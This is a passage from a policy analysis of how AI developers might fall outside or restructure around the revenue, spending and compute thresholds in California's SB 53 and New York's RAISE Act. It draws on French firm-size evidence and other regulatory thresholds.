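| Open-weight developer such as DeepSeek | Too little training compute | None |
| Maker of distilled or efficient models | Too little training compute | None |

If the company that earned $300 million in 2026 had spent $1.2 billion on research that year, it would have the heavier duties from January 2027, a year earlier than under the revenue test. If it had spent $700 million, the change would make no difference. Ball's version adds up spending over 36 months, so it would cover a developer that spent $700 million in each of two years.

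DeepSeek would stay exempt under either version because both state laws start at 10^26 operations. Lowering that figure to 10^25, as Anthropic proposed in 2026, would still leave DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 3 percent short. A threshold of 5 × 10^24 would cover V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5, but not DeepSeek-V3.2, which Epoch AI estimates at 4.2 × 10^24. That threshold would also be less than a quarter of the estimated compute of GPT-4, a 2023 model, so many developers without especially dangerous models would have to file reports. Unless DeepSeek also met the revenue or spending test, it would have to file only the seven basic facts and incident reports.

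## Whether companies can avoid the line by restructuring or moving

Safe Superintelligence and DeepSeek escape the heavier duties without trying to. Another developer might do so deliberately by dividing its business so that no part looks large, holding its revenue or training compute just under the limit, or moving its work somewhere with weaker rules. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because California publishes no list of large frontier developers and New York's list will show only the companies that file. For now, the best evidence of how easy avoidance would be comes from the wording of the laws and other industries' experience with size thresholds.

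### Splitting the company

The simplest way to avoid the threshold would be to put the research lab and the product in separate companies. The lab would then have a frontier model but no revenue, which would all go to a product company that had never trained a model. California prevents this by adding affiliates' revenue together. The enacted text of SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries. This covers parents, subsidiaries and sister companies, even if they are linked through a chain of holding companies. The definition has no geographical limit, so a foreign parent's sales count too.

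The act does not define control. A majority shareholder plainly has it, but an investor with 30 percent of the shares, a board seat and the contract to supply all the lab's computing power is a harder case. Suppose a cloud company with $100 billion in revenue held such a stake in Juniper, the hypothetical lab that spends $2 billion a year on research and sells nothing. Juniper would be a large frontier developer if the stake amounted to control, and would otherwise have only the basic duties. The two companies could avoid the additional duties by drafting their contract to keep the investor's influence just short of control, which they might want to do for other reasons anyway.

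The clause can also apply to small companies. The controlling person can probably be an individual. If so, a startup whose founder also controls a supermarket chain with $600 million in sales would have the heavier duties from the year it began training a frontier model.

A less obvious gap is that affiliates count toward the revenue test but not the compute test. If one subsidiary pretrains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and its sister company then applies another 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold, and on a literal reading neither subsidiary has. Because the duties fall only on frontier developers, no one would have them for this model.

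New York's wording is better here. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that amended the RAISE Act, defines a person to include a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert", which would cover the two subsidiaries. SB 53's chapter on frontier developers has no such definition. A California court might still reach the same result, because the act requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. The legislature could remove the doubt by counting a developer's compute together with that of its affiliates. That would not hurt a startup that fine-tunes another company's open model, since the startup and the model's developer would not be affiliates.

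### What the accounts leave open

Even when it is clear whose money counts, each company measure leaves some room for choice about what counts as revenue or spending. Much of that room comes from ordinary commercial arrangements that a developer might adopt without considering the law.

Gross revenue is the simplest measure, but neither state's act defines it. Suppose a startup supplies its model to an independent cloud company, which sells access for $900 million and passes on half. If accountants treat the cloud company as the seller, the startup has $450 million in revenue and stays below the threshold. If they treat it as the startup's agent, the startup has $900 million in revenue and pays a large commission. A company heading for $505 million could also put off the heavier duties for a year by moving a few large December sales into January.

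A threshold based on AI revenue, as in Anthropic's 2026 framework, also requires someone to decide how much of a package's price to attribute to AI. A software group might have 10 million subscribers who each pay $240 a year for a package that includes an AI assistant, for a total of $2.4 billion. If it attributes 15 percent of that to AI, it has $360 million in AI revenue and falls below the $500 million line, but at 25 percent it has $600 million. The group itself would probably make the first estimate, and there may be no market price for the assistant alone to check it against. California avoids this dispute by using total revenue, though that measure seems crude for a conglomerate.

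Research spending is harder to measure when a lab pays with something other than cash. An investor might pay for its shares partly with $800 million in cloud credits, which the lab uses to train models while spending $700 million in cash on salaries and everything else. The lab's research used $1.5 billion in resources, but if it wanted to stay below a $1 billion threshold, it would argue that it had spent only $700 million. Ball's draft statute reduces this risk by tying the figure to standard accounting rules, under which the credits would normally count as a cost. In a joint project, two unaffiliated partners could each spend $600 million on the same model and both stay below $1 billion, though the model cost $1.2 billion.

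Capital expenditure is the easiest figure to move to another company. A property company could build a $3 billion data centre and rent it to a developer for $700 million a year. The construction cost would appear in the property company's accounts, and the developer could use the whole site while reporting almost no capital expenditure. The rent would probably still count toward a research spending threshold, at least for the part of the site the developer uses for research.

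Arrangements like these often lower one figure while leaving the other unchanged or even raising it. They would therefore achieve little under Anthropic's 2026 framework, which covers developers with either high revenue or high research spending, but they could let a company avoid a law that requires both. SB 53 falls in between because its single financial test is fairly hard to manipulate, but a company that got below it would not face a second one.

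### Whether courts would see through it

Ball and Ramakrishnan gave four examples of how the law already deals with companies that divide themselves up to avoid a rule:

- veil piercing, in which a court disregards the legal separation between a company and its owners because they have abused it;
- substantive consolidation, in which a bankruptcy court pools the assets and debts of related companies;
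- the integrated enterprise test, which treats nominally separate companies as one employer under labour law;
- common-control tests in banking regulation.

Some of these doctrines would suit a transparency law better than others. Courts rarely pierce the corporate veil, and when they do, it is usually to make owners pay a company's debts. Veil piercing would be a slow and uncertain way to establish that a lab should have published a safety framework. The labour and banking tests fit better because they help decide which rules apply to a business. California and New York wrote a test of common control into their statutes, so they rarely need the older doctrines when measuring revenue. The sample clause in the Carnegie paper had no affiliate provision and would have depended on those doctrines much more. Ball's later draft statute added an affiliate provision.

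The other part of the reply is that only a few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier, so an attempt at evasion would be particularly obvious. That is convincing for a company like OpenAI or Google, because journalists, investors and employees would probably notice within days if either moved its research into a new entity with a separate budget. It is less convincing for a lab that few people watch. An obvious arrangement may also be lawful. Minority investments, reseller contracts and leased data centres are all visible and normal, and the doctrines that Ball and Ramakrishnan list are mostly aimed at structures that hide a single business behind several names.

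Fines should discourage the cruder schemes. A large frontier developer that releases four models in a year must produce nine main documents. If it wrongly claimed to be small and produced none of them, California could seek up to $1 million for each, or $9 million. New York could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, or $25 million if it counts eight of the nine as later violations. Assuming compliance costs $5 million a year, the false claim would save money on average only if the chance of being caught and fined the full $34 million were below about 15 percent. A developer with a reasonable argument about the meaning of "control" would probably pay much less, because the size of the fine depends on the severity of the violation.

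### Staying below 10^26

Ball and Ramakrishnan thought compute thresholds were easier to game than spending thresholds. It is unclear what compute should count, such as whether to include work repeated after a training run fails, so a company could choose the method that kept its model just below the line. The two warned that regulators who suspected this might start auditing training practices, which would burden companies and use up government resources without making anybody safer.

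Training compute is also harder to check than revenue, because few people outside the developer have records of a training run. Counting chips would reveal only large discrepancies. If 14,300 chips, each with a top speed of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, run for 90 days at 40 percent of that speed, they perform about 10^26 operations, and at 36 percent they perform about 9 × 10^25. An inspector who knew the number of chips and the dates could easily disprove a claim of 10^25, but would need the developer's logs to disprove a claim of 9 × 10^25.

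A developer could also stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 and report the figure honestly. A model trained with 1 percent less compute is hardly any worse, but staying below the line would be a poor long-term plan for a company competing to build the best model. The largest training runs have been growing about fourfold a year, so a lab that started level with its rivals and stayed at the line would have a quarter of their training compute after one year and a sixteenth after two. The plan could suit a company that is content to follow the leaders at a distance, and such a company may be dangerous too, given how quickly capabilities have spread.

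The two tests also differ in whether a developer can stop meeting them. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, with no expiry date, so a company that crosses the compute threshold once cannot lose that status by training smaller models later. Revenue is measured each year, so a company that earns $520 million one year and $480 million the next is free of the heavier duties from the start of the third year.

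### French companies with 49 employees

The most detailed evidence on how companies respond to a size threshold comes from France. Companies there with 50 or more employees have had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, appoint a union representative and report detailed information about their staff to the Labour Ministry. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2012, revised 2016) uses data on the whole population of French firms from 1995 to 2007. Among manufacturers in 2000, far fewer firms had 50 employees than 49.

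Garicano and colleagues inferred the cost of the rules from the sizes of firms. Normally there are many small firms and steadily fewer large ones, and the numbers follow a smooth curve called a power law. In France the curve has a bulge just below 50 employees and a dip just above it, and beyond the dip it continues at a lower level. They used these distortions to estimate that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, mainly through higher unemployment, because French wages do not fall easily. With fully flexible wages, the loss would have been 1.3 percent. Workers lost most, and small firms gained because they paid lower wages and escaped the rules.

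In their model, a firm compares the profit it could make at 49 employees with the profit at its preferred size after paying the costs of the rules. Better-managed firms give up more growth by staying small, so only firms that would have ended up slightly above the line stay below it. In one illustration, a labour tax of 1 percent and a small fixed cost are enough to leave no firms between the threshold and 60 employees.

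The same comparison suggests that few AI companies would hold back their sales to stay small. A developer that keeps 20 percent of each extra dollar of revenue as profit, and would spend $5 million a year on compliance, gains from holding its revenue at $500 million only if that revenue would otherwise have been less than $525 million. If audits raised the compliance cost to $20 million, that limit would rise to $600 million. Even a company in that range would not stay there long. If demand for its models doubled each year, it would have to turn away about half its customers in the second year to remain exempt.

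Later research suggests that the peak in French firms at 49 employees partly reflects misreporting. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* compares two sources on the same firms. The peak appears when employers declare their own size in tax documents, but not in figures reconstructed from individual workers' social security records. The paper concludes that a large proportion of employers manipulate the size they declare. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) report the same behaviour in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*. If much of the peak is misreporting, the threshold kept fewer firms small than it seemed to, and the large estimated loss to the economy is open to question. However, Garicano and colleagues tested whether allowing for evasion changed their results and found them robust.

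The misreporting is the more useful finding for AI laws. A French employer with 53 staff could write 49 on a form, and the difference showed up only in a second set of records. A frontier developer in California also decides for itself whether its revenue has crossed $500 million. The state could check that claim against tax returns or audited accounts, which exist for other purposes, but it has no comparable record for training compute.

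France's experience is also an imperfect guide because it concerns thousands of ordinary firms, and a statistical bulge can show up only among many. With perhaps ten frontier developers, a regulator would have to look at each company's accounts. The costs may also differ in form. *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2012) describes the French rules as a combination of a payroll tax and a sunk cost that a firm pays the first time it reaches 50 employees. Writing a first safety framework is mostly a sunk cost, which gives a company some reason to delay crossing the line but little reason to shrink back afterwards.

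Companies listed in the United States generally do not need an outside auditor to check their internal financial controls if their public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold, is under $75 million. A company can reduce its float, and so stay below the threshold, without shrinking its business if insiders hold more of the shares. A private AI lab has no public float and so no direct equivalent of this method, but the example shows that a financial measure can change without a change in the activity a law is meant to regulate.

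In the other example, from banking, Congress in 2018 raised the main threshold for stricter federal rules on large banks from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had roughly $200 billion when it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review that year blamed the bank's management, but also found that lighter regulation had weakened supervision. Congress had moved the line above the bank, so it did not need to split up or hide assets to avoid the stricter rules. AI developers may also find it cheaper to lobby for a higher threshold than to reorganise around an existing one. The comparison is limited because a bank's assets are a fairly direct measure of what its failure could damage, while a lab's revenue is a poor measure of what its model can do.

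### Leaving the state

Moving the head office out of New York would do very little to avoid the RAISE Act, which applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the act as covering developers that make their models available there. A company in Texas that sells to customers in Manhattan is therefore covered, and so is one whose only link to the state is a team of researchers in Brooklyn working on the model.

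To avoid New York's act, a developer would have to stop serving New Yorkers. A company with $600 million in revenue that made 6 percent of its sales in the state would lose $36 million a year in sales. It would save only part of the cost of compliance, because California would still require most of the same documents.

The reach of California's law is less certain. SB 53 has no territorial clause, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* concludes that it "may have extraterritorial application". Californian courts generally presume that state laws apply only within the state, so the answer would depend largely on the duty at issue. A report due when a company releases a model has an obvious connection to California if Californians can use the model, but a summary of the risks from internal use has hardly any if the company, its staff and its computers are all in Texas. Moving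 only the data centres would not help a company that stayed in San Francisco, because the act's definitions do not depend on where the data centres are.

The table applies these rules to developers that have each trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

| Developer | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Moves from San Francisco to Texas and keeps selling nationwide | Covered | Strong case for coverage, because it sells there |
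| Makes the same move but uses its models only internally | Outside the act, unless some development or operation is in New York | Within the wording, but a court might not apply it |
| Foreign company with paying users in both states | Covered | Strong case for coverage |
| Foreign company that only publishes its weights | Probably covered once someone runs the model in New York | Uncertain |

Relocation is therefore most useful to a lab that has no customers, and so no sales to lose. Such a lab is already exempt from the heavier duties if it and its affiliates have no revenue, so moving would free it only from the basic ones. If a legislature replaced the revenue test with a spending test to cover companies like Juniper, those companies would have more to gain from leaving.

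New York's law can apply to foreign developers, but it may be hard to enforce against them. Its definition of a person does not depend on nationality, and a developer's worldwide revenue counts toward the $500 million threshold. But the attorney general has to bring a civil action, and a company with no office or assets in the United States may ignore it. The state can't hold a local host responsible instead. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that companies that only use, license or host other developers' models are not frontier developers. If an American cloud company offered a Chinese frontier model to customers in New York, the disclosure duties would stay with the Chinese developer. Extending those duties to hosts would make the law easier to enforce, but it could burden startups that build on open models, and many hosts would not know how the model was trained or tested.

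### Differing state rules

A developer that never considers moving can still lose time and money because states have different rules. Matching definitions help because a company that has determined it is a large frontier developer in California knows it is also one in New York. They also remove any reason to choose between the two states based on their thresholds, but they don't discourage a move to a state with no such law.

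States may interpret the same statutory wording differently. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that states with similar compute triggers could count training compute differently, leaving a model covered in one state and exempt in another. New York's new office might explain in its rules how to treat a reseller's revenue or a failed training run, while California may have to wait for a court or the legislature to settle these questions.

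A federal law could address both relocation and the cost of differing rules. Under a single national threshold, a lab would gain nothing by moving from California to Texas. It could still move abroad, but Congress could make disclosure a condition of serving American customers.

Whether a federal law also reduced the cost of differing rules would depend on what happened to the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Even without preemption, California and New York can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. Developers would still have to send New York copies of the reports. This would save them from filing under several deadlines, but the states' revenue thresholds and the duty to publish a framework would remain.

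Full federal preemption would be the simplest option, but any drafting mistake would then apply nationwide. If Congress overrode the state laws and left "revenue" or "control" undefined, a developer that got around the federal threshold would no longer have to get around New York's as well.
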